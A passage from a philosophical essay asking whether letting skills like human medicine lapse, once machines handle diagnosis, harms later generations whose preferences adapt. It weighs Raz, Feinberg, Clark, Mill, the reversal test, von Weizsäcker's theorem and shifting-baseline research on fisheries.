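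Zwarthoed objects that this reasoning treats successors' preferences as if they formed independently of what we leave. To apply her objection to the example, suppose that a person who would have preferred medicine, but who grows up with only music, has a probability *a* of coming to value music at 10. The average with music alone is then 7 + 3*a*, so keeping medicine is worth only 3(1 − *a*). That is nothing if adaptation is certain and a little if it is only likely. The present generation can reduce that value further by teaching children to love music, which costs less than running a medical school.

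So uncertainty about what later people will want gives a reason to keep options open only to the extent that their preferences fail to adapt, and the objection's first premise is that preferences mostly do adapt. Uncertainty about their circumstances can give a reason even if preferences adapt, since people whose diagnostic systems broke down would need doctors whatever they had learned to enjoy. But in the delegating society the systems do not break down.

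### Berlin's tyrant

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin defined political freedom as the absence of obstacles to what a person wants to do. He withdrew this definition in the introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969) because it implies that people can become freer by wanting less. On that definition, a tyrant could free his subjects by conditioning them to stop wanting whatever he denied them. Berlin concluded that a person's freedom depends on which options are open to her, whether or not she wants to take them.

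The argument applies even without a tyrant, because if eliminating a want does not make a person free, it makes no difference whether someone eliminated it on purpose or it never formed. Joan is less free to practise medicine than her great-grandmother was, even though she is indifferent to it.

The defender can agree, because premise (3) is about harm, and Joan might be less free without being worse off. Someone who thinks freedom matters only because it helps people get what they want will see no loss when an option that nobody would have taken disappears. Berlin's argument shows that we cannot measure people's freedom by what they want, but it does not show that more freedom is good for a person who is content with less.

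Berlin thought that the extent of a person's freedom depends partly on how important different possibilities are in her plan of life and how much her society values them. Medicine has no place in Joan's plan, and her society does not value being able to practise it, so her lack of that option barely counts against her freedom on Berlin's measure. Adaptation therefore affects the measure after all, and a critic needs a standard of importance that does not come from the wants or customs of the people concerned.

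### The man in the pit and the hounded woman

Joseph Raz offered such a standard in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). His subject was autonomy, which he understood as being partly the author of one's own life. He set three conditions for it:

1. The person has the mental abilities to form fairly complex intentions and plan how to carry them out.
2. She has an adequate range of options.
3. Others do not coerce or manipulate her.

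Joan meets the first condition, and the third if nobody has lied to her about medicine. It is harder to say whether she has adequate options, a question Raz approached through two imaginary people.

A man falls into a pit and cannot climb out. He has enough food and water to live there for the rest of his life, but he can decide only such things as whether to eat now or a little later. A woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her. Any decision she makes may kill her, and she spends all her strength and ingenuity on staying alive. Neither of them can shape their own life, because he has only trivial choices and the need to survive dictates all of hers.

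Raz inferred that adequate options must include some with long-term consequences as well as small everyday ones. They must give a person more than one way of preserving the life she has, including her deepest projects and relationships as well as her survival. The options must also be varied. Raz remarked that choosing among hundreds of identical houses is no real choice compared with choosing between a flat in town and a house in the suburbs.

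He proposed a test for whether options are varied enough. A person must be able to keep up activities throughout her life that together use "all the capacities human beings have an innate drive to exercise", and must also be free to leave any of them undeveloped. The drives he listed are for physical activity, for things to see and hear, for imagination and affection, and for something to occupy the mind. The man in the pit fails this test even if he comes to like the pit. Cultures train these drives differently, but he thought that everyone has them, so we can use the test to compare societies and also generations, which makes it useful against the objection.

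Nobody could like life in the pit, and that alone may seem to explain what is wrong with it. To remove this doubt, the philosopher Steven Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, imagines a person with few or no significant options who happens to lead exactly the life she would have chosen. She has no control over her life. Wall thinks she lacks autonomy, which would make her life go better whether or not she valued it. If he is right, premise (3) is false, because closing off her options can harm her without frustrating her or making her feel worse.

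Wall openly assumes that autonomy is good for people regardless of their attitude to it. Raz argued more narrowly that people in modern industrial societies need autonomy to prosper because their institutions depend on it, as marriage does where people choose whom to marry. He did not claim that nobody could live well in a society organised around other expectations. A defender of the objection can therefore argue that if successors' institutions eventually stop requiring people to make choices for themselves, Raz's argument may no longer apply to them. Our society would then have an autonomy-based reason to keep options open for its own members, but perhaps not for their distant descendants. To avoid this conclusion, a critic has to defend Wall's stronger claim.

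Raz also held that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue what is good. This limits what later generations could be owed, since nobody has to keep open the option of owning slaves. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* criticises Raz's claim as too strong, and Wall suggests that a person may be more autonomous for turning down a worthless option. But worthless options are usually plentiful, so a generation does not need to make an effort to pass them on.

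### Whether plastic trees are enough

Davradou and Wood (2000), in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*, had already used Raz's idea of adequate options to justify conserving the environment. Zwarthoed applies the idea to the Plastic Trees World, where everyone is prosperous and people are the only living things left. She thinks only the test of variety could condemn this world, since its inhabitants are not fighting to survive and have important decisions to make. Bird-watching would disappear, but she does not require each generation to preserve every way of life.

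A real forest lets people exercise the capacities on Raz's list. They can climb trees, listen to birds, invent stories about the woods and work out how leaves make sugar. But Zwarthoed admits that people can also exercise these capacities without the forest, by travelling in cars and planes, using gym equipment, playing computer games, looking at difficult art and studying mathematics. The artificial world may therefore pass the test, in which case Raz's account would give no more reason to object to plastic trees than preference satisfaction did. She calls this conclusion disappointing and reexamines what the test requires.

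Raz did not say how far adequate options must allow people to develop their capacities. Zwarthoed distinguishes a Sufficient Interpretation, which requires options that let a person develop them to a sufficient degree, from a Full Interpretation, which requires options that let her develop them to the fullest. Zwarthoed chooses the latter because Raz thought an autonomous person must be able to choose a life of self-realisation, meaning the full development of all her capacities, even if she decides against it. On the Full Interpretation, a world without real trees is inadequate if they help people develop some capacity further than plastic ones could.

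Zwarthoed then needs evidence that they do, and she draws it mainly from a review by the psychologist Terry Hartig and his colleagues. Some of it concerns recovery from mental fatigue. In one study, students proofread better after spending time in a nature reserve than after time in a city or relaxing indoors. But she doubts that this evidence helps much. An artificial place might have the same effect if we knew what caused it, and if nature refreshes people only because they like it, the effect could disappear once their tastes adapted.

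She puts more weight on learning. Outdoors, people can more easily tell what they control, since they know they can walk to the next hill but cannot stop the rain. A job-seeker who fails to find work cannot easily tell whether it was his fault. Natural surroundings also do not judge anyone, which may help people's self-esteem. And the variety of living things gives children much to name, classify, enjoy and fear, although she says the evidence about children's development is limited.

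Much of this would survive in the Plastic Trees World. Zwarthoed describes it as still having sky, clouds, soil and seas, so its inhabitants could still get caught in the rain and climb mountains without being judged. Only the argument from variety depends on living things. Zwarthoed also notes that the studies compare people who have little contact with nature with people who have more. None of the participants lived in a world without nature, so the results are weak evidence of what people would lose in one.

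She presents her last argument as speculation. Living things are complicated, and people did not design them. Without them, almost everything complicated that we encountered would be made by people. Encounters with things that have nothing to do with human purposes might stretch our imagination and understanding in a way that artefacts cannot. I find this the most persuasive part of her case, though no experiment supports it. She is suitably cautious in concluding that nature is "likely" to belong in an adequate range.

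Taken literally, the Full Interpretation makes a range of options inadequate whenever adding an option would let people develop a capacity a little further. No generation could leave a range that met this standard. Zwarthoed replies that she is only working out what we should measure, and that how much each generation must save is a separate question. That is fair, but "adequate" then no longer describes a level that a generation could reach and stop at.

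The result for medicine depends on how broadly we define human capacities. If the relevant capacity is occupying one's mind, Joan can develop it fully by studying mathematics. If it is working out what is wrong with a frightened person who depends on the answer, she cannot develop it, because that is what doctors do. Raz's short list favours the broad description. The narrow one makes every profession a separate capacity, so the loss of falconry would be objectionable too. A critic needs something in between, such as the capacity to make difficult decisions on which other people depend. Joan might exercise this capacity by raising children or captaining a lifeboat, but if machines took over those tasks as well, the delegating society would begin to resemble the pit.

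Wall also raises the problem that everyone shares the drives Raz describes, but people's gifts differ. Raz also wrote that an autonomous person needs options that let him develop "all his abilities". If this includes individual talents, we would have to check each person's options separately, which we cannot do for people who do not exist yet. But a country that closes its medical schools can be confident that some of the people born there later will have a gift for medicine, and they are the people most likely to lose by the closing.

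Wall also gives the defender some help. He thinks that a set of options does nothing for a person's autonomy if none of them engages her, however valuable they are. He uses the term "vital options" for those a person needs to continue the life she has chosen. A man who has organised his life around a family farm may lose his autonomy if the market destroys such farms, even if he has plenty of other jobs to choose from. Medicine was a vital option for Joan's great-grandmother, who lost the life she had chosen when she lost it. It is not a vital option for Joan, who has lost part of the range of lives she could have chosen. On Wall's view, Joan's claim to medicine is therefore weaker, though not for the reason the objection gives.

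### The child in a closed community

Raz's test for an adequate range of options may rule out little. Wall concludes that the Old Order Amish, a Christian community in North America that keeps apart from modern society, pass it because they move about, work with their hands, love their families, sing and think. Yet he thinks the community surely does not give its members an adequate range of options.

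The philosopher Joel Feinberg discussed Amish schooling in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980). In 1972 the US Supreme Court had allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after eighth grade, at about fourteen. Feinberg argued that some of an adult's rights already belong to the child, and that others hold them in trust for her until she can use them. A baby cannot walk down the street, but someone who cut off its legs would already have violated its right to do so. In the same way, an education that prepares a child for only one kind of life can violate her right to choose among several, even before she is old enough to choose.

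Suppose Miriam grows up in a community stricter than the Amish. She learns to farm, sew and pray, and she knows almost nothing about the world outside. At thirty she is happily married and says she would not change anything. According to premise (3), her upbringing did her no harm. According to Feinberg, her parents violated her right to be able to choose if they left her unable to live any other way, and her contentment does not undo that violation. Similarly, we would not excuse someone who took a child's inheritance just because she grew up with simple tastes.

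Critics have replied that every upbringing closes options. A child who speaks one language at home will probably never speak another in the same way. The philosopher Claudia Mills, in a 2003 article on Feinberg's essay, argued that parents cannot keep every future open and should not try to. A girl who samples a dozen activities may never learn what it is like to be devoted to one. Secular parents in a city also close options, since their daughter will probably never have Miriam's unquestioning faith or belong so completely to one place.

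This objection is strong against a right to as many options as possible, which Feinberg sometimes seemed to mean, but weaker against a right to an adequate range. Parents who bring up a child in one language and one religion can still teach her to read, tell her truthfully how other people live, and give her skills she could use if she left. Miriam's parents did none of these things. The difference is one of degree, so reasonable people will draw the line in different places, but we can still tell a narrow upbringing from one that leaves a child unable to live any other way.

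Joan's position resembles Miriam's but differs in two ways. Joan's parents told her the truth about medicine and taught her everything that anyone could teach, so if someone violated a right of hers, it was the generation that let the last medical schools close. And Miriam could, with help, leave her community and learn what other people know, but Joan cannot, because when a whole society closes an option, no outsiders are left to keep it going.

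Closed communities can even widen the range of options in the society around them. If a few villages in the delegating society had kept training their own doctors for religious reasons, Joan might have found a teacher there. She would have had that option because the villagers had restricted their own. Feinberg's right protects the villagers' children, so a society that relied on such villages to preserve medicine would be using those children to keep options open for everyone else.

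### What to keep, and in what form

The lawyer Edith Brown Weiss, in *Sharing Water Resources with Future Generations*, defines the conservation of options as each generation's duty to maintain the diversity of the resource base. The duty covers only the kinds of diversity that keep the whole system robust. For fresh water, this could mean keeping rivers and aquifers usable and maintaining desalination technology. She extended the principle to culture in a paper for a 1987 conference, reprinted with *Climate Change, Intergenerational Equity, and International Law* (Brown Weiss 2008), and recommended conserving what traditional peoples know about useful plants and harsh climates. The principle also seems to cover skills such as diagnosis.

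Brown Weiss wanted a principle that does not depend on predicting what later people will value. One of her examples is the natural gas that producers burned off from deposits containing helium before anyone recognised its value. The example works because later people needed the resource whether or not their ancestors had kept it. Birdsong and the practice of medicine are different if, as the objection claims, people stop valuing them once they are gone. Not knowing what later people will value is then a weaker reason for keeping them.

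Her principles also have a basis that does not require predicting what later generations will value. She asks what a generation would want if it did not know its place in time, and answers that it would want to receive the planet in at least as good a condition as any other generation did. The legal scholar Paul Barresi (1997), in *Beyond Fairness to Future Generations*, describes this as a minimum level of equality between generations in the richness of what they inherit. A defender of the objection could reply that such a generation would not care about losing things it would never miss. That depends on whether its members would be thinking about their satisfaction or about the lives open to them, and the two sides disagree about this.

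In *Intergenerational Justice as Opportunity* (1982), the economist Talbot Page (not the Edward Page discussed earlier) starts instead from ownership. He compares the present generation to someone staying in a friend's house for a month. A decent guest replaces the food he has eaten and mows the lawn, without asking whether his friend might come to like long grass. Page argues that we did not make the resource base, in which he includes the culture and technology that earlier generations left, so we may use it but not run it down. Byron had a right to burn his own books, but we have no right to destroy every copy of Shakespeare's plays. This reasoning applies easily to medicine, which nobody now alive invented. It does not require exact replacement, since a guest who cannot find the same rice may leave something similar. A defender could say that the diagnostic systems are a similar replacement,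 which is right if medicine is only a way of curing people.

We can preserve an option without keeping it in use. We might cut down the forests and store the seeds, so that any generation that wanted trees could plant them. Zwarthoed doubts that this would be enough, because someone who has never seen a tree may be unwilling to spend much effort on growing one. Choosing to walk in an existing wood is also a different option from choosing to plant one. She accepts the paradoxical result that leaving successors free not to plant trees might reduce their autonomy. A preference theorist will answer that successors who have the seeds and do not want trees have made their choice. But if none of them has ever seen a tree, their unwillingness is a poor guide to what trees are worth.

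If the delegating society had kept a complete library of medical textbooks and recorded cases, Joan could in principle have taught herself medicine, but without patients or anyone to correct her mistakes, and she would have needed some reason to begin. A single small hospital where people still made diagnoses, with the systems checking their work, would have cost more than the library but far less than the old medical schools. Joan could have visited it at sixteen and watched a doctor at work before deciding that she would rather play the cello.

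## Whose preferences should judge the narrower world

At sixteen, watching a doctor in that small hospital, Joan would have known something of both ways of living. Most critics of narrow worlds, including Barry, Nussbaum and Zwarthoed, have known only a wide one, where they grew up among real trees and human doctors. A defender of narrow worlds can fairly ask why people raised in a wide world should judge a narrow one.

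Every generation closes some options and opens others. Many people could once steer a boat by the stars, recite an epic from memory or plough with oxen, and few can today. We do not feel that our ancestors harmed us by letting these skills go. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, an Egyptian king warns the inventor of writing that people who rely on it will stop exercising their memories. He was probably right, but few people mind the loss. If every closed option harmed everyone born afterwards, each of us would have been harmed thousands of times, often by people inventing something useful. It is easier to believe that losing an option does not harm people who never miss it.

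The regrets of older people do not refute this, since their wants formed while the option was open.

A critic can explain our lack of grievance differently. People may have lost something when recitation declined but gained more from books. If so, "harm" sounds like the wrong word because we came out ahead, though we can be glad of the trade and still have lost something.

### The Milky Way

For most of history, anyone who went outside on a clear, moonless night could see the Milky Way. In *The New World Atlas of Artificial Night Sky Brightness* (2016), Fabio Falchi and colleagues used satellite data and readings from the ground to estimate that artificial light now hides it from more than a third of humanity where they live, including about 60 per cent of Europeans and nearly 80 per cent of North Americans. Christopher Kyba and colleagues (2023) analysed over 50,000 reports from volunteers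 who compared the stars they could see with charts, and concluded that the sky had been brightening by almost 10 per cent a year. At that rate, a child born where 250 stars are visible would see only about 100 from the same place at eighteen.

Most people in bright cities seem not to mind that they can't see the stars. When an earthquake cut the power in Los Angeles before dawn in 1994, people telephoned the Griffith Observatory to ask about the strange sky. Ed Krupp, its director, later recalled realizing that they were asking about the stars.

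An actual-desire theorist will say the callers were no worse off without the stars, because they had not wanted to see them. A hedonist will ask how much they would have enjoyed a dark sky and what the lights gave them in return, such as a safer walk home and football in the evening. Most of them had probably lost a little, and a few, who would have spent every summer looking at the stars, had lost a great deal.

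If city-dwellers had to choose between seeing the stars and having street lamps, they could reasonably choose the lamps. But some of the light that hides the stars comes from badly shielded lamps that shine upwards and help nobody find their way. To that extent people gave up their view of the stars for nothing, which would be bad even if nobody ever noticed the loss.

### Reasons to leave later people alone

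Suppose people in the year 2500 live under permanently bright skies. The philosopher Martin Golding argued in *Obligations to Future Generations* (1972) that we are badly placed to say what such distant people should want. He thought we owe people something only if they belong to our moral community, which requires that they share enough of our idea of a good life for us to know what to want for them. The more distant they are, the less we know about their circumstances or ideals. He suggested that if we have any obligation to distant generations, it may be an obligation not to plan for them.

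A footnote in *Justice and Future Generations*, a paper on the theory of the political philosopher John Rawls, objects that Golding's account introduces an odd and undesirable relativism. The delegating society shows why this matters, because if what we owe people depends on how far they share our ideals, a generation can reduce its obligations by letting its children grow up with different ideals.

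Golding's advice also does not favour closing options. A generation that lets the last medical school close has planned for its successors just as much as one that keeps it open, and the closure will be harder for them to undo. A defender cannot answer by repeating the earlier point that uncertainty about later people's wants is no reason to keep options open if those wants will adapt to whatever we leave. Someone confident that they will adapt cannot also claim not to know what later people will want.

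Many liberals think a state should also be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life, so it should not save a forest on the grounds that the people in power prize forests. Clark (2020), in *Neutrality, nature, and intergenerational justice*, sets out this argument before attacking it. Rawls measured people's shares in "primary goods", such as income, which are useful whatever someone wants to do with her life. If a state handed out basketballs instead, it would favour people who like basketball, and forests seem more like basketballs than like income. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin similarly treated a dispute between the builders of a dam and the defenders of a small fish, the snail darter, as a clash of preferences for voters to settle.

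Rawls's principle for future generations does not protect the fish either. It requires each generation to save enough for the next to maintain just institutions, and a country can have just institutions without any wildlife. Clark takes Barry's world of plastic trees and stipulates that its inhabitants have just institutions, all their basic needs met and an adequate set of options, so that world passes Raz's test.

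Clark replies that neutrality, properly understood, leads to the opposite conclusion, because its purpose is to let people design their own lives. Someone who wants to live as a samurai today will have little success, but she can still make a sword and try. A birdwatcher in a world without birds is like someone today who wants to live among dinosaurs. People who come to value a way of life that has gone out of fashion can try to revive it, but if we destroy something it requires, we decide in advance that nobody will live that way. Clark takes this idea from Dworkin, who accepted that a liberal could object when development makes a way of life impossible for later generations.

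Clark doubts that fair voting would prevent this. She imagines a community that owns a hundred acres of forest and votes, perhaps unanimously, to clear one acre for a basketball factory. The next year it clears another for a museum. Eventually half the forest is gone, though nobody has treated anybody unjustly. A cleared acre is likely to stay cleared, but the community can vote the next year to clear an acre it has preserved. Clark argues that even a unanimous generation is not entitled to make a way of life impossible, because it cannot vote on behalf of its successors. It may abandon space exploration to build basketball courts, since later people can reverse that.

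She leaves open how narrowly to define a way of life. If "being outside" counts as one, a generation could hardly fail to preserve it, but if skiing at a particular resort counts as one, the duty becomes unreasonable. She expects the right answer to fall somewhere in between.

The distinction between impossible and difficult is less useful for the Milky Way and for medicine than for birds. Lighting a city makes stargazing difficult but not impossible, because the stars are still there. People in the delegating society still fall ill, and if the textbooks survive, an enthusiast could take up medicine again, much like the would-be samurai. Clark's argument therefore supports preserving warblers more strongly than preserving skills, unless an unbroken line of teachers counts as something a generation can irreversibly destroy.

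Clark says that people should be able to pursue whatever they do or might value. A defender of the narrower world will ask who, among people with thoroughly adapted wants, might value birdwatching. Clark need not find such a person, because on her view we were wrong to decide the matter for them. But this is a claim about fairness to future people, and it gives no reason to think that they would be happier with birds.

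### Each world looks best from inside

Suppose we ask people to rate two worlds from 0 to 10. The scores below are invented.

| | Rating of the wide world | Rating of the narrow world |
|---|---|---|
| People formed in the wide world | 9 | 4 |
| People formed in the narrow world | 4 | 9 |

Someone who grew up in the wide world compares the ratings in the top row and concludes that narrowing would be a disaster. Defenders of adaptation rightly object that people who grow up in the narrow world will disagree, since they will rate their own world 9. But if we keep the options open, our successors will grow up in the wide world and rate that world 9.

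Defenders tend to mention only that Joan does not miss medicine. If the medical schools had stayed open, young people would have spent years training, taxpayers would have paid for it, and doctors would have worked at night. Those people would not have missed the leisure and lower taxes they could have had without the schools, because they would never have had them. The psychology in premises (1) and (2) of the objection, that wants form around what is available and people do not miss the rest, applies to them as well as to Joan. Successors will be content whether or not we close the options, so their contentment is no reason to close them.

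Counting everyone's ratings does not settle which world is better. If a share *p* of the people we ask grew up in the wide world, the wide world's average rating is 4 + 5*p* and the narrow world's is 9 − 5*p*, so the wide world rates higher only if more than half of them grew up there. Since our choice determines where later people grow up, they would vote for whatever we had chosen. This is a small instance of Elster's charge that utilitarians have no guidance if preferences adapt without limit.

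A defender can reply that she claimed only that successors have no complaint, not that their contentment favours closing anything. The decision then depends on the costs to the present generation, and medical schools are expensive. This reply is consistent, but it gives up the more attractive claim that the narrow world is a gift to later people, since by the same reasoning they would not have missed the gift. It also means that we are closing the schools for our own convenience, which makes Rendall's worry about parents who take more than their fair share relevant, whether or not the children mind.

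The critic also has to find reasons elsewhere, because horror at the narrow world comes from the top row and has no more authority than Joan's indifference. Those reasons might include what Nussbaum thinks people are owed, or the chance that the diagnostic systems will one day fail. It may also matter that a wide world can become narrow later, while a narrow one may never be able to widen, but only if we could be wrong about something besides contentment.

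The symmetry fails where people do not adapt. Before anaesthetics were invented, surgical patients did not miss them, but they were in agony. If one world contained such suffering, its own inhabitants might rate it only 6, and the other world would then be better by the standard of contentment. This supports introducing good diagnostic systems but not closing the schools, since a country can have both.

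### Judges who have lived in both

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed ranking two pleasures by asking people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them clearly prefer one, without feeling morally obliged to, it is the more desirable. He thought someone who disagrees because she knows only one side is not a competent judge. Nobody in the table is a competent judge by this standard, since each group has lived in only one of the worlds.

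Many people can competently judge the value of seeing the Milky Way, since anyone who has lived in a city can spend a few nights in a desert and say whether the stars were worth the trip. But most people who make such trips were already interested in the stars, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence about everyone else. A power cut is a better test because it shows the stars to people who didn't seek them out, although a few nervous telephone calls before dawn are not enough to settle the question.

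In the delegating society, only the people who lived through the change could judge it, and they disagreed. Joan's great-grandmother missed practising medicine for the rest of her life, Paul was glad to stop drafting laws, and Ruth's opinion of diagnosis was sour grapes. Their preferences had all formed in the wide world, so even if they had agreed, their judgment would have been open to doubt. After they died, nobody could learn what practising medicine was like, so there could be no new judges.

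To do better, we would need people who had moved in each direction. Suppose some people raised in the wide world spent ten years in the narrow one, while others did the reverse. If both groups ended up preferring the wide world, that would be good evidence for it. If each group preferred the world it had just lived in, people would merely have got used to things, and the tie would remain. It would also remain if each group preferred the world of its childhood. Emigrants and people who leave closed communities give us a little evidence of this sort, but nobody can run the experiment for an option that no longer exists anywhere.

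Mill himself thought that most people lose the capacity for nobler feelings if their work and company do not exercise it, and then settle for lesser pleasures because these are the only ones they can get or still enjoy. This is close to a theory of adaptive preferences, but it allows an admirer of the wide world to dismiss unwelcome verdicts. If Joan tried medicine at forty and disliked it, the admirer could say that she had lost her capacity for it. Unless we have some independent way of telling whether she had lost that capacity or simply dislikes medicine, Mill's test can only favour the wide world.

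### A bias towards what we have

Both groups in the table prefer the world they know. Something similar happened when researchers asked two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other, to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) reports that 60.2 per cent of the customers with reliable service chose to keep it, and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of the customers with unreliable service, 58.3 per cent kept theirs and 5.8 per cent chose the other group's. Roughly a third of each group chose one of the remaining four combinations.

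Bostrom and Ord count this as evidence of status quo bias, which they define as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the present state. They distinguish this bias from attachment, which may explain the results of another experiment. Researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a large bar of chocolate and then let them swap, and about 90 per cent kept what they had. The students given mugs may have grown fond of them, which would not be a mistake. Bostrom and Ord think attachment is less likely to explain the electricity customers' choices.

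Joan's liking for her world may also be an attachment, and she need not justify it. But Bostrom and Ord point out that someone making an ethical judgement must do more than report their own likes. They should count people's attachments among the consequences of a change, though they may still misjudge how strong those attachments will be. This applies to ministers deciding whether to close a medical school and to ministers deciding a century later whether to open one.

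The test starts from a dispute about genetic enhancement. Some people think that raising human intelligence safely would have bad consequences overall. Bostrom and Ord ask them whether lowering it would have good ones. Most would say no, and they then have to believe that our present intelligence is about the best amount. That would be a coincidence, since few of the possible amounts could be the best, so the burden of proof shifts to them. According to a passage from the paper on LessWrong's page *reversal test*, people can often meet this burden, so the test does not show that it is always wrong to prefer the present state.

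We can apply the test to the number of difficult skills a society keeps alive. Suppose someone in the wide world thinks it would be bad to lose medicine. We can ask her whether it would be good to revive navigation by the stars or the recitation of epics. If she says no, she has to explain why the skills her own generation happens to have are the right ones. She might reasonably answer that medicine has living teachers and that it is harder to revive a skill than to continue it. She might also answer that medicine matters more than epics, but she would have to argue for that.

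Joan's contemporaries, who see no point in reopening a medical school, face the same question. They might want people to keep teaching the cello, cooking and mathematics even if machines did these just as well. In that case, they too must think that society closed exactly the right options. They may answer that people enjoy the cello, but their great-grandparents could have said the same about medicine.

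The test is therefore useful against anyone who trusts the view from inside her own world, but it does not show which world is better. It can also miss people who accept further change, because a citizen who would happily close the conservatoires too is consistent and so passes.

### Improvements that never go in a circle

Economists have a related problem. They usually judge an economy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, but if the economy changes those preferences, it also changes the standard they judge it by. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2005) considers two states that each look better to people used to them, as in our table, and says that a timeless comparison between them is not really feasible. He proposes to compare them through time, by asking whether a person could get from one to the other by steps that each seem to her an improvement.

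His definition of adaptive preferences is narrower than the one we have used. It requires that if a person used to A would rather have B, she still prefers B to A once she is used to B. Familiarity always counts in favour of what one has. Someone who instead tires of whatever she gets could switch between A and B for ever and think each move an improvement.

In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), von Weizsäcker proves that, under certain conditions, people with adaptive preferences cannot go round in a circle like this. The general proof is long, but he gives a short one for a special case. Write U(B, a) for the value that a person used to A places on B, and assume that people value a thing most when they are used to it. Suppose she moves from A to B and then to C, and welcomes each step. Then:

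U(A, a) < U(B, a) ≤ U(B, b) < U(C, b) ≤ U(C, c)

The strict inequalities hold because she welcomes each move, and the others hold because getting used to something never lowers its value to her. So the value of what she has, once she is used to it, goes up with every step. No series of improvements can return her to A, because A would have to be worth more to her than it was at the start.

In our table, people used to the wide world and people used to the narrow world each give their own world a 9. By this proof, the score must rise along any series of improvements, so no such series can lead from either world to the other. If people used to the narrow world gave it 9.5, improvements might lead there from the wide world but could never lead back, and von Weizsäcker would count the narrow world as better. But this compares scores from people whose preferences were formed in different worlds,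 which his general theorem doesn't require. The theorem ranks states only by whether a person can reach one from another by steps she prefers at the time.

The theorem requires that people can have goods in any amount, however small, and that having more of everything is always better. It also restricts how a person's willingness to trade one good for another may change as her wants adapt, and assumes that only her own past consumption shapes those wants. In the 2005 paper, he assumed rather than proved that improvements never go in a circle, and derived the ranking from that assumption.

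The need for the first condition is clear from an example he gives with three states.

- Used to A, a person ranks B first, then A, then C.
- Used to B, she ranks C first, then B, then A.
- Used to C, she ranks A first, then C, then B.

These preferences are adaptive in his sense, because whenever she prefers to move, she is still glad of it afterwards. Yet she goes from A to B to C and back to A, welcoming every step. With only three states to choose from, she cannot move by small amounts, and closing an option is often a similar all-or-nothing change. A species survives or dies out, and a country's last teacher of medicine is either alive or dead. The 2005 paper notes that its proof does not carry over to goods that come only in whole units, so the theorem is least secure for the losses that worry critics most.

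Where its conditions hold, the theorem shows that a series of improvements will not bring people back to where they began, even if their wants change along the way. It does not show that they will reach the best state they could. Von Weizsäcker's example is health care, which Britain, Germany and Switzerland finance in different ways. He thinks that the people of each country strongly prefer their own system, that one of the three is probably best, and that the other two countries will not switch to it because the change would look like a loss at first.

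He is more optimistic about entrepreneurs, who can introduce a product that most people would have voted against but approve of once they have it. He thinks this later approval helps to justify the project. But if people come to like whatever they get used to, their approval is weak evidence, and so is Joan's approval of the diagnostic systems.

A defender of the delegating society could still appeal to its history. Patients welcomed faster diagnosis, taxpayers welcomed cheaper training and pupils welcomed easier careers. If each step was an improvement, perhaps the narrow world ranks higher. But a critic could describe the disappearance of Clark's forest in the same way, as a series of votes that each pleased the voters. Joan herself took none of these steps, whereas the theorem follows one person whose wants change with her own experience. Von Weizsäcker only sketches an extension to many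 people, in which the same people are present throughout. By his definition, a path improves an economy only if nobody on it becomes worse off by the preferences she has at the time, and Joan's great-grandmother became worse off when the clinic took away her patients.

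## Evidence from environmental history that each generation takes a poorer world as normal

In von Weizsäcker's theorem, one person goes through a series of changes and welcomes each of them. Fish stocks and forests have more often declined through a series of losses, with different people living through each one. If people judge a loss by what they knew when they were young, each generation may think its own loss is small and know nothing about the others.

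In *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995), the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that his own profession was taking depleted stocks as normal. To judge whether a fish stock is in trouble, scientists need a baseline, an earlier state to compare it with. Pauly thought each generation of scientists used the stocks it found at the start of its careers. Those stocks shrank during their careers, and the next generation took what was left as its baseline. He expected the profession to get used to the disappearance of species and to set its targets too low.

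Shifting baseline syndrome is a gradual change in what people accept as normal, because they do not know or remember earlier conditions. In *Shifting baseline syndrome* (2018), the ecologists Masashi Soga and Kevin Gaston give the example of Japan, where forest still covers more than 70 per cent of the land. Most of that forest was once old growth, but by 2000 timber plantations and other altered woods had taken over much of the area. Someone who grew up among the planted trees has no particular reason to suspect that anything has been lost.

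The psychologists Peter Kahn and Batya Friedman noticed something similar in 1995, when inner-city children tolerated more environmental damage than the researchers had expected. Kahn later called it environmental generational amnesia.

### Forgetting and never knowing

Researchers now distinguish generational amnesia from personal amnesia. In generational amnesia, younger people do not know what the environment used to be like because they never saw it and nobody told them. In personal amnesia, people who lived through a change come to believe that things were always as they are now.

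The objection depends on generational amnesia, because its second premise is that successors neither want nor miss the closed options. Personal amnesia would also help a defender of the objection, who could then concede much less harm to people who lived through the change, like Joan's great-grandmother.

In 2009 Sarah Papworth and colleagues set out what a study must show to establish that baselines have shifted. Records other than the interviews must confirm that the environment changed. To establish generational amnesia, the study must also show that people's perceptions vary with age or experience in line with that change, so that people who started earlier know of richer conditions. Without independent records, researchers cannot rule out memory illusion, in which older people recall an abundance that never existed. If people of every age overlook a change equally, the explanation may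 be what psychologists call change blindness rather than generational amnesia.

### Fishers, villagers and garden birds

Most of the early evidence came from fishing communities. Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) interviewed 108 fishers from three generations in the Gulf of California, where fish stocks had fallen by at least 60 per cent in fifty years. The oldest fishers named about five times as many depleted species as the youngest, and about four times as many once-rich fishing sites. Old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large reef fish, on their best day ever as young fishers had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realized that large fish had ever been common.

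Older fishers would have better records even in a sea that never changed, because they have had more chances of a record day. That could hardly explain a 25-fold difference. But Lizzie Jones (2021), in *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, a doctoral thesis that reviews the field, does not accept the study as confirmation, because the researchers treated age as a direct measure of experience and did not compare the fishers' answers with matching biological data.

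*Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports that 73 per cent of older beach-net fishers at Arraial do Cabo, on the Brazilian coast, recognized that people had overfished a species of shark, while beginners believed that the shark was naturally rare there. It also reports that fish the community once ignored or used as bait have become its main catch.

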